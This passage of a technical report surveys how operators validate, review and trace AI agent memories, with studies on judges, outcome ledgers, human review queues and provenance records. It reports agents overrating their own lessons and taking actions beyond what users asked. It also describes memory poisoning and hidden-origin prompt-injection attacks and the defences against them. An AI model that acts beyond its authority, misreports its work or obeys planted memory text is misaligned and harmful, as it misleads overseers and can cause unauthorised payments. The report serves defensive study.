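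True labels may still matter elsewhere. Memory added only 1.2 points in total, which left little room for better labels to show an advantage. The agent retrieved memories for only a third of the questions. It retrieved a past case only if a summary of its question was almost identical to the new one, with a similarity of at least 0.99, so the memories hardly had to generalise. Lowering that threshold to 0.9 reduced accuracy to 64.8%.

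A wrong score also does limited damage in this setting. It may lead the agent to favour the wrong tool out of six, but the agent still sees what that tool returns. A wrong lesson about negotiation, by contrast, can change what the agent writes to every supplier. In other settings, agents that grade their own work too generously let wrong examples build up in memory, as the database-query agent did.

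### Spending a few expert labels

An expert may have time to grade a few tasks when the company sets up the agent. Asgari and colleagues assumed ten graded tasks for each type of work. They took the grades from the benchmark's correct verdicts instead of an expert, and compared two ways of using them.

One was to adjust the judges, using six labels to help choose which judges to keep, how to combine their scores and what score counts as a pass. The system adopted the change only if the adjusted judges agreed better with the other four labels and made no more errors of either kind. The other option was to give the ten graded runs to Agentic Context Engineering, the lesson-writing system, so that it started with lessons based on correct verdicts.

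| Use of the ten labels | Success without labels (%) | Success with labels (%) | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the judges | 82.4 | 84.4 | 2.0 (0.2 to 3.8) |
| Starting memory with graded runs | 81.2 | 84.0 | 2.8 (−4.6 to 10.2) |

The first gain looks more reliable, but the labels may not have caused it. The adjustment changed only one of five sets of judges, the one for retail customer service. Yet the gain was 0.8 points on customer service and 3.2 on AppWorld, where the labels had not changed the judges. The adjusted system used the same judges in every repeat, while the unadjusted one wrote new judges each time. That difference, or chance, could explain the gain.

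Even after this step, the judges passed between 13% and 53% of failed attempts, depending on the type of work. A pass from the same judge is less reliable when the agent fails more often. For example, the retail judges passed 53% of failed attempts and 75% of successful ones. At those rates, if the agent succeeds 84% of the time, about 12% of the attempts that pass are really failures. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, the share is 62%.

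Another way to work with few labels is to predict the missing ones. *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this while training a model's weights, so its results bear only indirectly on stored lessons. The researchers labelled attempts at 20% of the training questions and linked each question to similar ones. A small network then used these links, along with the model's reasoning and answers, to predict whether the remaining attempts were correct.

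| Labels used in training | Ten benchmarks, 1.5B model (%) | Ten benchmarks, 3B model (%) | Truthful answers, rated by a model (%) | Human preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% true labels only | 62.7 | 75.7 | 36.7 | 57.3 |
| 20% true labels, the rest predicted | 68.1 | 77.0 | 39.6 | 59.0 |
| 100% true labels | 70.5 | 79.1 | 44.9 | 63.0 |

On the ten benchmarks, which have checkable answers, training on a fifth of the labels alone brought the smaller model to 89% of the full-label score and the larger one to 96%. Adding the predictions raised these figures to 96.6% and 97.3%, which closed 69% of the remaining gap for the smaller model and 39% for the larger one. On the last two tasks, where success is a matter of judgement, the predictions closed about a third of the gap.

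Luo and colleagues also flipped half of the predicted labels at random, and the smaller model lost only 1.0 point. Labels flipped half the time carry no information, so most of that model's 5.4-point gain apparently didn't depend on accurate predictions. They did not test systematic errors, such as a judge that always rates confident advice higher. The labelled fifth was about 1,100 questions, far more than most experts would grade.

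### A ledger of help and harm

Instead of judging a lesson in advance, the operator can record what happens when the agent uses it. SelfSuite counts how often each lesson was used and how often success or failure followed, and lessons that keep preceding failures lose priority. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, studies a score based on such counts. In its simplest form, it is

successes / (successes + failures).

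A score based on two or three uses can be extreme by chance. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure pulls the score towards 50%, and this effect fades as real uses accumulate. Simsek also doesn't judge a lesson until it has been used a minimum number of times, which was ten in one simulation.

Here is a ledger for the negotiating agent, which succeeds in 60% of its negotiations overall.

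| Lesson | Uses | Successes | Failures | Score (%) | Adjusted score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about volume discounts | 40 | 26 | 14 | 65 | 64 |
| Mention a rival's quote | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25 | 33 |
| Set a deadline for replies | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 27 |

The last two lessons have the same score, but the deadline lesson has more evidence behind it. A lesson with no effect would do as badly as one success in four about 18% of the time, so the operator should keep counting results for the other lesson. It would do as badly as five in 20 only about 0.2% of the time, which is reason enough to suspend the deadline lesson and investigate.

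The deadline lesson may still not be the cause of poor results if the agent uses it mainly with difficult suppliers. In one of Simsek's simulations, the most useful memories came up only in hard tasks, and the scores were negatively correlated with the memories' true value (−0.33). Counting only hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14, which is still poor. In another simulation, a valuable memory and a nearly worthless one always appeared together and got the same score. Their scores began to differ clearly only when the valuable one appeared alone in about 30% of runs. Simsek didn't test the ledger on a working language-model agent.

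Counts of how often a lesson helped or harmed must come from task outcomes, not from the agent's opinion of the lesson. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had learned to always give a non-empty answer when finishing a task. The model that reviewed its runs tagged this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. But many tasks required no answer, and the agent gave one in 69.0% of those tasks with such rules in its prompt, compared with 37.5% without them.

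The proposed remedy sorts an agent's lessons into eight groups and includes each group in a random half of practice tasks. Randomizing makes difficult tasks and other lessons about equally common whether or not a given group is included, so the difference in success rate estimates that group's effect. The system keeps the groups that help, then compares them on new tasks with the full set of lessons and with no lessons. Across 19 settings, this method averaged 66.9% success, compared with 55.5% with all lessons, 54.1% with none and 53.8% when the agent chose which lessons to keep.

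*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) also reports better results from deleting memories than from observing their use. However, *MemCredit* (2026) describes how deleting memories one at a time can miss their importance when two contain the same necessary fact, because removing either one may change nothing.

### Telling harm from bad luck

How long the operator has to wait depends on how harmful the lesson is. The table gives the approximate numbers of negotiations needed for an 80% chance of detecting the harm, with a 5% risk of wrongly judging a lesson harmful when it has no effect. These figures assume that negotiations succeed 60% of the time without the lesson.

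| Success rate with the lesson | Uses needed if the 60% is known exactly | Tasks needed if a random half use the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16 | 60 |
| 40% | 37 | 150 |
| 50% | 150 | 610 |
| 55% | 600 | 2,400 |

The random comparison takes about four times as many tasks for the same precision. If a single outcome has variance σ², the average of n uses has variance σ²/n. When n tasks are split into halves, each half's average has variance 2σ²/n, and the difference between the two averages has variance 4σ²/n. But the random comparison doesn't require the operator to assume that the lesson's tasks were as easy as the rest.

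An agent that uses a lesson twice a week would need at least four months to detect that the lesson lowers success from 60% to 40%, and nearly a year and a half if it lowers success to 50%. Delayed outcomes make detection take longer. As in ZayxShawn's test, the 5% risk of a false alarm applies to each lesson separately, so a large memory will produce some.

Measurements on real agents are similarly imprecise. In *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 314 questions with and without a skill and could determine its effect only to within about 4 points. The effect also depended on what else was in the library. One skill added 8.4 points, but only 1.8 after they removed a related skill. This is why Pham and colleagues measure groups of lessons, at the risk of discarding a good lesson with the rest of its group.

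### Probation

An operator who can't wait for the ledger can put a lesson on probation. The agent may use it only in low-stakes tasks, with a note that it is unconfirmed, and the system removes it unless its record meets a set standard by a set date. This seems sensible, but little direct evidence supports it. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time* (2026) may describe the closest published design, which stores individual episodes first and periodically turns patterns that recur in successful ones into candidate procedures. Recurrence is weak evidence, though, as the fifty successful uploads with `--legacy` showed.

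A short probation catches mainly very harmful lessons, so the limit on stakes provides more protection than the trial. Suppose the system removes a lesson if it succeeds at most three times in its first ten uses, and the usual success rate is 60%. The system will remove about 5% of harmless lessons, 65% of those that lower success to 30%, and 17% of those that lower it to 50%.

### Storing the record, or nothing

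The agent can also store a record of the deal instead of a general rule, with the supplier, date, messages, price and a blank field for the outcome. Du considers the step from such episodes to rules fragile and hard to validate. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often benefit from individual episodes but don't reliably draw lasting lessons from them, and recommend storing episodes separately from any rules drawn from them. A record also preserves the circumstances, which Liang and colleagues consider essential for safe memory.

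Records take up more space than lessons, and agents can copy mistakes from them, as the health-records agent did. But leaving the outcome blank at least avoids presenting an unjudged deal as a success, and someone can fill it in when the goods arrive.

Operators can also store nothing, and they should compare that option with the others instead of assuming that some memory is better than none. In experiments by Pham and colleagues, the first set of lessons an agent wrote with Agentic Context Engineering helped in five of 11 settings, made little difference in two and did harm in four. The worst set in any run lowered success by 69.6 points. But an operator who stores nothing also gives up the best results, such as a set of lessons that raised success on simulated household tasks from 74.9% to 97.5%. In rare, high-stakes negotiations, the agent may never collect enough outcomes to tell a good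 lesson from a bad one, so it makes sense to store only lessons that a person has approved.

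## Sending proposed memories to human reviewers

A person can judge lessons that no test covers, but an agent can propose lessons faster than anyone can read them. An operator who wants human approval therefore needs a way to decide which proposals a person should review.

### Sorting proposals before anyone reads them

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) presents GovMem, a sorting system for companies that run many agents. In such a company, the same claim may appear in several agents' logs and look well supported. If five deployment agents report that uploads need `--legacy`, they may have discovered this separately or all read the same help text.

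GovMem first merges similar observations into one proposed memory and records where each one came from. It then groups observations that share a source, a prompt or a tool, so observations from five agents that read the same help page count as one piece of support. Next it searches for counterexamples, such as an upload that succeeded without a flag the memory says is required, and assigns the memory a scope, such as one repository or software version. Finally it stores the memory, rejects it or sends it to a human reviewer.

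The researchers tested this on 120 proposed memories from their own project's logs and reports. Human labellers considered 67 of them safe to store. The table compares GovMem with three other policies. Some of the counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Policy | Stored automatically | Unsafe among those stored | Sent to a person | Safe among those sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check source and scope only | 105 | 39 (37.1%) | 5 (4%) | 0 |
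| GovMem | 31 | 1 (3.2%) | 83 (69%) | 37 |
| Review everything without independent evidence | 61 | 2 (3.3%) | 59 (49%) | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 (9.7%) | 45 (37.5%) | 2 |

GovMem cut the unsafe share of automatically stored memories from 37.1% to 3.2%, mostly by passing work to human reviewers. The third policy, which is much simpler, sends reviewers every claim whose evidence isn't independent and applies the source-and-scope check to the rest. It did about as well and needed less review. Two of the 61 memories it stored automatically were unsafe, compared with one of 31 for GovMem, and these are too few errors to tell the policies apart.

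The simple rule may work because proposals with independent evidence were much less likely to be unsafe. In part of the sample, about 15% of the 46 proposals with independent evidence were unsafe, compared with about 84% of the 37 whose evidence was copied, shared, untrustworthy or of unknown origin. GovMem sent 25 of the 46 proposals with independent evidence to a person, which accounts for much of its extra work.

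The GPT-5.5 judge made more mistakes, but only two of its 45 referrals were safe to store. An operator could therefore discard them all unread and lose two good memories out of 67, while discarding GovMem's queue would lose 37. The judge may have had an advantage because the researchers used a GPT model to suggest labels before people made the final ones.

All of these figures come from a small sample. On the 35 proposals that the researchers had set aside during development, GovMem's unsafe share was 11.1%, apparently one error in nine, with a 95% interval of 0 to 37.5%. An earlier test sent a much smaller share of cases to review, only 15%, but those cases were invented and built around the signals that GovMem checks for.

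### What review costs

Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 memories a week and a reviewer needs three minutes per proposal. GovMem would send 692 of them to a person, and reviewing those would take about 35 hours (692 × 3 / 60). The last column below assumes that the reviewer mistakenly approves a fifth of the unsafe proposals in the queue.

| Policy | Review hours a week | Unsafe memories stored with perfect reviewers | Unsafe memories stored if reviewers miss 20% |
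|---|---|---|---|
| GovMem | 35 | 8 | 85 |
| Review everything without independent evidence | 25 | 17 | 102 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 19 | 58 | 130 |

Choosing the judge over the simple rule saves about six hours a week but, with perfect reviewers, lets in about 42 more unsafe memories. Under GovMem, however, a reviewer who misses a fifth of the unsafe proposals lets in about 77 of them, while only eight get in automatically. Past a certain point, improving the reviewing therefore makes more sense than improving the sorting. Having two people read each proposal would double the reviewing hours, not counting time spent settling disagreements.

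### Two reviewers, one pile of proposals

Qi and colleagues also tried GovMem on public logs from two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. They picked 133 of the 361 proposed memories for close human review. Eleven had passed an extra verification check, 72 already looked suspicious but would have been stored by GovMem, and 50 were borderline. Two reviewers labelled each proposal as safe, unsafe or in need of further review, then resolved their differences.

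The reviewers judged none of the 133 proposals safe to store automatically, rejecting 114 and leaving 19 for further review. The researchers had picked out doubtful cases, so this doesn't mean that the whole pool was worthless. More worryingly, the reviewers rejected all 11 verified proposals. The supposed verification was often routine test output, a warning or a list of files.

Before discussing their differences, the reviewers had given the same label to 78 of the 133 proposals, or 58.6%. That sounds moderate, but two people who mostly reject things will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance, then

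κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

pₑ is how often the reviewers would agree if each assigned labels at their usual rates without reading the proposals. Kappa is 0 if they agree no more often than that, and 1 if they always agree. Here kappa was 0.208, which implies a pₑ of about 0.478. The reviewers' agreement was only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect.

They agreed slightly less often (56.4%) on how a proposal's pieces of evidence depended on one another, but kappa was higher, at 0.397, because that question had more possible answers and agreement by chance was less likely.

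Most of the disagreements were over whether to reject a proposal or look at it again. A memory is not stored in either case, so these disagreements affect reviewing time more than what gets stored. Even after two readings and a discussion, 19 proposals still had no final answer, so the three minutes in the calculation above may be too low. Clear written rules for when to reject would probably help, as would a deadline after which an unresolved proposal lapses.

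### What the reviewer should see

GovMem's labellers saw the claim, its scope, links to its evidence, how the pieces of evidence depended on one another, and any counterexamples. They recorded a decision with a short reason. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, adds a comparison with what is already stored, like the line-by-line comparison programmers use to review code changes. The review page for the upload lesson might look like this:

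| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed memory | Uploads need the `--legacy` flag |
| Change to current memory | New entry, replaces nothing |
| Evidence | One failure without the flag and one success with it, a minute apart |
| Independence | Both from the same run |
| Scope | Proposed for all servers, observed on one |
| Counterexamples | Uploads to this server succeeded without the flag last month |

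A reviewer who sees this could reject the lesson in seconds. The reviewer would have to search the logs or guess if given only the sentence "uploads need the --legacy flag".

Approval prompts sometimes leave out the consequences of approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 31 of them the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do. A memory affects later tasks, so it would help to show the reviewer a few recent tasks in which the agent would have retrieved it.

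Rejecting or editing a proposal should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. It cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra work.

### Attention wears off

The best evidence on how carefully people review agents' proposals over time concerns code and permission requests, not memories. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code on GitHub over seven months. They approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

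The agents may have improved, and the researchers had no measure of code quality to rule that out. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a backlog.

Managers seem unlikely to spot tired reviewers by looking for blander comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, found no steady decline in the variety, technical detail or usefulness of their wording, even as approvals rose.

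*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and each saw one permission prompt for a plainly dangerous command. Every tester should have refused it, so the result doesn't depend on whether the agents had improved. Only 13.6% refused. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic was making the case for that classifier. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, so people guarding their own systems may do better.

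More encouragingly, according to the same page, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them for approval, compared with only 3% of permission requests. Plans may deserve rejection more often, but it's also plausible that people read more carefully when decisions are substantial and less frequent.

Fewer prompts alone don't ensure careful review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. Others first set standing rules, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because some participants were recruited only for the second group,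 and its members saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about.

The first group spent about eight seconds on each action. At that speed, a reviewer would finish GovMem's 692 weekly proposals in about an hour and a half. An operator who has set aside 35 hours for the work should be suspicious if the reviewer finishes it in a single morning.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a reason to put memories about permissions or deletion in a separate, shorter queue, so that reviewers don't overlook them among formatting preferences.

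Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. An operator can also measure reviewers' attention directly by planting bad lessons in the queue, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, while making sure that none can reach the real memory. If a reviewer approves 10 of 50 planted lessons, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 33%. At three minutes per lesson, this test takes two and a half hours and shows whether the other 35 hours of review are effective.

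### What current products offer

LangChain's agent-building tool requires users to approve every change to memory, mainly to guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads (Chase, 2026, *How we built Agent Builder's memory system*). Users can turn this requirement off. In the related product Fleet, they can accept, edit or reject each change, but LangChain tells them to disable approval for agents that run on a schedule, which would otherwise wait indefinitely. Agents that work unattended can then change their memory without human review. A safer design would queue the proposed memory for review and let the agent continue without it.

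Anthropic offers review in batches through a process described in *Dreams*. A model reads an agent's memory along with up to 100 past sessions and writes a reorganised copy. The original stays unchanged, and the developer can inspect the copy before using or discarding it. The developer makes one decision instead of hundreds, but could easily miss a bad lesson in a large rewrite, so they should compare the two versions entry by entry.

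GitHub Copilot's memory keeps citations to the code behind each fact, and much of the control over it comes after storage. GitHub says repository administrators can view the stored facts and delete any that are wrong. When Copilot does ask permission to store something, the prompt now states whether the entry will be private or visible to everyone working on the repository, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). Administrators can also switch the feature off for a whole repository.

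ChatGPT users mostly don't choose what it remembers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found no explicit request behind 96% of 2,050 stored memories, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reported that 95% of 7,051 memory updates were automatic. The first study searched for words such as "remember", so it may have missed requests phrased differently.

### Reviewing after storage

Reviewing a memory after the agent has stored it may be enough if a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, as with a preference for bullet points. A lesson about who may delete customer records doesn't meet that condition, and neither does one that every agent in the company will read.

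An agent can use a bad memory many times before a reviewer sees it. If it uses the memory ten times a day and reviewers check new memories once a week, the memory can affect up to 70 tasks. The operator can limit the harm by keeping unreviewed memories out of high-stakes tasks and by reviewing a memory as soon as the agent has used it a few times.

A reviewer who finds a bad memory needs to be able to trace where it came from and reverse it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from, and a way to restore an earlier version. But restoring the earlier version doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime, such as rewriting a correct test or sending a supplier the wrong offer.

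## Recording the source and evidence of each memory

An operator can trace a bad memory to its source only if the system recorded that source when the agent stored the memory. This record and the supporting evidence make up the memory's provenance. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) set the demanding standard that an operator should be able to trace every entry back to the event that created it, through any summaries and merges in between. They argue that restoring an earlier state of the memory and proving that a deletion was complete both depend on such records, which few published designs keep.

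### What to store beside a memory

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do. It lists what an agent should save with each memory, including the type of source, the time, the author, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed that evidence, and later changes. The table adapts this list, adds a few fields, and uses the upload lesson as an example.

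| Field | Entry for the upload lesson | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and type | "Uploads need the `--legacy` flag", a rule the agent inferred | Treat it more cautiously than a direct observation |
| Source | Command log of run 418 | Reread what happened |
| Author | The deployment agent, with its model version; no user asked for the entry | If the entry is wrong, review others by the same author |
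| Time observed | 12 May, 10:14 to 10:15 | Compare with outages and upgrades |
| Time valid | Unknown | Stop using the rule when its period ends |
| Environment and version | Server 3, server software 5.2, upload tool 2.8 | Check again after an upgrade |
| Evidence | One upload without the flag failed with a connection error; one with the flag succeeded 65 seconds later | Judge how strong the support is |
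| Scope | Observed on one server, claimed for all | Keep the agent from applying the rule elsewhere |
| Derived from | Two log entries and the command's help text | Find this entry if one of them turns out to be wrong |

The date an agent observed a fact can differ from the period in which the fact was true. If every server needed the flag until an upgrade in March, an observation from February is still a correct record of that day, but the rule no longer applies. If the memory has only one date, a reader can't tell whether it is merely old or no longer valid.

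This record shows that the lesson has weak support, because it comes from only two attempts on one server, about a minute apart. An operator can also look up the time of the failure in the network's own log and find the fault that the agent never saw.

The record should also include each later use of the memory and what the agent did, so that a reader can see whether every successful upload used the flag.

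### Facts from the log and opinions from the agent

Some fields are more reliable than others. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the software running the agent records automatically, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent merely declares. Software can record times, versions and tool outputs, but deciding whether the evidence supports the claim takes judgement, however detailed the log is. An agent's own citations are the weakest kind of link, because an agent can cite a source that doesn't support what it wrote.

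The same distinction applies when the agent uses a memory. A log can show that the memory was in the prompt, but finding out whether it changed the agent's action requires a test such as rerunning the task without it. In the upload record, the two outcomes should therefore come directly from the log, and the explanation that the flag solved the problem should be labeled as the agent's opinion.

### A fingerprint of what the agent checked

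A note that records where an agent checked something usually doesn't include what was there at the time. For coding agents, *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) addresses this by storing a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the exact content the agent checked. If that content later changes, its digest no longer matches the stored one.

The digest should cover as little of the source as possible. Hsu and colleagues generated codebases with 96 program behaviours each, then released an update that affected about 17 of them. Comparing whole files flagged about 88, because a change to one entry in a table flagged every behaviour that read the file. Their system points to the individual entry instead.

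The system also records the strength of the evidence separately from its freshness, because a claim's evidence can be strong but out of date. If the source has changed and the new content is unavailable, the system marks the claim as unprovable so the agent doesn't have to guess.

In the test, agents sorted earlier claims into unaffected, affected and unprovable after an update. With a small Claude Haiku model, agents given records with digests did better than those given prose notes or no notes in all seven codebases. With a larger Sonnet model, agents given digests scored perfectly, but those in the other two groups often did too, so that comparison was inconclusive. The study had only 42 sessions, all on artificial code.

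### How GitHub Copilot checks its memories

GitHub Copilot, a widely available set of AI coding tools, uses a simpler version of this idea. When one of its agents finds something likely to matter in later tasks, it stores a subject, a fact, citations to lines of code, and a reason for remembering the fact. In an example from GitHub, an agent notices the same version number in a client library, a server file and the documentation. It stores the rule that the three numbers must match and cites the line where each appears.

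At the start of a session, Copilot loads the repository's most recent memories. It instructs the agent to read the cited lines before applying a memory. If the code contradicts the memory or the lines no longer exist, the agent should store a corrected version. If the citations are sound and the memory is useful, the agent should store it again. This renews the memory's date and postpones its deletion, since Copilot automatically deletes entries that go unused for 28 days.

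GitHub checks memories when agents use them because code differs between branches, the parallel versions that developers work on. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot can store facts from pull requests (proposed code changes) that developers closed without merging. The check is meant to stop those facts from affecting Copilot's behaviour unless the current code supports them. It takes only a few read operations and added no significant delay in GitHub's tests.

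This check works best for facts that can be read directly from the code. The three cited lines can show that the version numbers match today, but not that they have to match. The upload lesson could pass the check every time if its citation pointed to the help text, which shows only that `--legacy` exists.

GitHub tested the system by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the memories, though it gives no counts. These were fairly easy cases, and a false rule would be harder to catch if it cited real, relevant code that seemed to support it.

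GitHub also ran A/B tests, comparing its agents with and without memory on different groups of users. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Feedback on the code-review agent's comments was 77% positive with memory and 75% without. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.00001).

These results are good evidence that Copilot's memory is useful, but they don't show how much the citation checks contribute, because the comparison group had no memory. Measuring that would require a third group whose agents used memories without reading the citations. Merging is also an imperfect measure of quality, since developers sometimes merge code with mistakes in it.

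### Links that agents don't follow

Copilot can instruct its agents to check every memory they apply because checking one means reading only a few lines of code, which is quick. An agent whose sources are long reports may have time to open only a few of them. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested which reports an agent chooses to open.

In the main experiment, a model acts as the growth manager of a software company. It inherits six one-line memories, each linked to an archived source record, and may open two of those records. According to one memory, discounts brought in 31% more new accounts but lowered renewals by 12 points and should not be repeated. In half of the episodes, a newer record has withdrawn that advice. The memory stays the same, so the model can discover the change only by following the memory's link. A competitor then cuts its prices again,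 which makes a discount tempting, and the model decides what to do.

Six Claude and GPT models followed the link in 20.1% of episodes, compared with the 33.3% expected if they had picked two records at random. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning in the memory with neutral text, the models followed the link in 66.9% of episodes. Agents may treat a memory that includes its own drawback as settled, but the experiment doesn't establish why they skipped the link.

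When the models chose their own checks and the advice was out of date, 77.3% of their decisions still followed the old memory. The agent acted on the new information in all 32 episodes where it opened the record containing the correction, but in only 2 of the 118 where it didn't. Claude Opus 5 never opened the record in these episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5 opened it 76% of the time. A repeat with new wording and a version about choosing a supplier gave similar overall results.

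Agents with a larger checking budget did much better.

| Records the agent may open | Opened the relevant record (%) | Expected from random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 17.0 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 41.7 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 88.7 | 66.7 |

Nakayashiki also kept the budget at two checks but required one of them to be of the relevant record. The number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. In a similar test on ten other models, it rose from 92 to 247 out of 250. An operator can't copy this directly, because it requires knowing in advance which memory is out of date.

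It is more practical to give agents a rule for choosing which memories to check. Agents did better with a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on an action they are considering. Telling them to prefer the oldest memories had no clear effect, and neither did showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory. In a store with three memories that state such limits, one of them out of date, agents allowed two checks opened the right record in 99.7% of episodes. Correct decisions rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150.

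Part of that success came from the test's design, since picking two of the three at random would find the right one two thirds of the time. With a single check, agents found it in 43.7% of episodes, compared with 33% by chance. The outdated memory also happened to limit the most tempting action. An agent following this rule might well skip the upload lesson, which adds a requirement rather than forbidding anything.

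The wording of such instructions can matter a great deal. In *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents one check and a note in the memory store about how to use it. The note either named the record to check or described the kind to look for, one that could overturn an option the agent wasn't planning to take. Across six models, the description worked better by 35 points. Claude Opus 5 chose the right record in all 40 runs with the description, but in none with the name and in none of 40 runs with both. On nine other models, the description's advantage was only 7.2 points and may have been zero, so operators should test the wording on the model they use.

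If software tracks which record replaced which, it seems better to have it attach the newer record to the memory before the agent reads it than to leave the choice to the agent. In Nakayashiki's experiments, agents that saw the correction nearly always followed it.

### When the source label gets lost

Provenance also matters for security, because an attacker may plant text that an agent later treats as its own knowledge. Labelling that text as untrusted helps only partly. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a statement that conflicted with the right action and changing only its source label. The statement lowered the models' score for the right action about half as much when it was labelled untrusted as when it was labelled trusted. The models were open-weight and mostly small, and the tasks deliberately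 included conflicting information.

The label can also disappear when the agent rewrites a memory. For example, "A web page gives the supplier's new account number as 4471" may become "the supplier's account number is 4471". *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls the second kind of entry "washed" and provides a benchmark that tests whether the missing source leads agents to take unauthorised actions.

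*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two further ways to hide an untrusted origin. A trusted tool may repeat the attacker's text, or the attacker may plant several copies that seem to confirm one another. Louck proposes that separate software, not the model, decide what to trust. The software labels each entry by the channel it came through, such as a user's message or a web page, and ignores what the text claims about itself. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted entry is also labeled untrusted. A value from an untrusted entry can determine a payment or another consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action.

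Louck tested this on eight models, using attacks that hid the origin in these three ways.

| Defence | Hidden-origin attacks that succeeded (%) | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 100 |
| Scoring the text for trustworthiness | 68 | 100 |
| Tracing which entries a memory came from | 47 | 100 |
| Permanent origin labels | 0 | 100 |

The label check takes about a millionth of a second, compared with about two seconds for a model to judge the text. It stopped every attempt in a test of four attack methods published by others. The main drawback is that users must approve legitimate actions that rest on a single untrusted source. The method also depends on correct labels, so a compromised tool that the operator still trusts remains a danger. Untrusted memories can also still bias ordinary answers.

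### When someone can edit the record

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMMARK*, point out a circular problem: if the source fields sit in the same editable store as the memory, anyone who can change the memory can change the fields that vouch for it. A common remedy is a log in which each digest covers both the new entry and the previous digest:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Here H is the function that computes the digest. Changing an old entry changes its digest and every later one, so the alteration can be detected. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the digests, so the operator should keep a signed copy of the latest digest somewhere the agent can't write.

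*MemLineage* (2026) keeps a similar log, adds a digital signature to every entry, and uses a graph to record which entries the agent derived from others. It blocks sensitive actions that depend too strongly on outside material. *MutMem* (2026) treats signatures and such logs as established techniques and also signs changes in how readily an agent retrieves a memory.

A log that reveals tampering helps with investigating an attack afterwards, but does not by itself prevent harm. When Louck removed the log from the origin-label system, the attacks still failed because the labels blocked them. An intact record also does not make a memory true. The upload lesson could have a valid signature and still be wrong.

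Zhang and colleagues' own method is for cases where the outside log is lost and only the memory store remains. An agent often has several equally good ways to word a memory or link it to others. Their system uses a secret key to choose among them, which leaves a hidden pattern called a watermark. Someone with the key could recover a complete 40-bit identifier from the final store, and the watermark barely affected how well the agents answered questions. The watermark can help establish which system wrote a memory, but not whether the memory is correct.

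Such protections are still rare. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of tracing systems and found no established guarantee against undetected changes. They also found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of provenance.

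## Withdrawing memories whose reasons have failed

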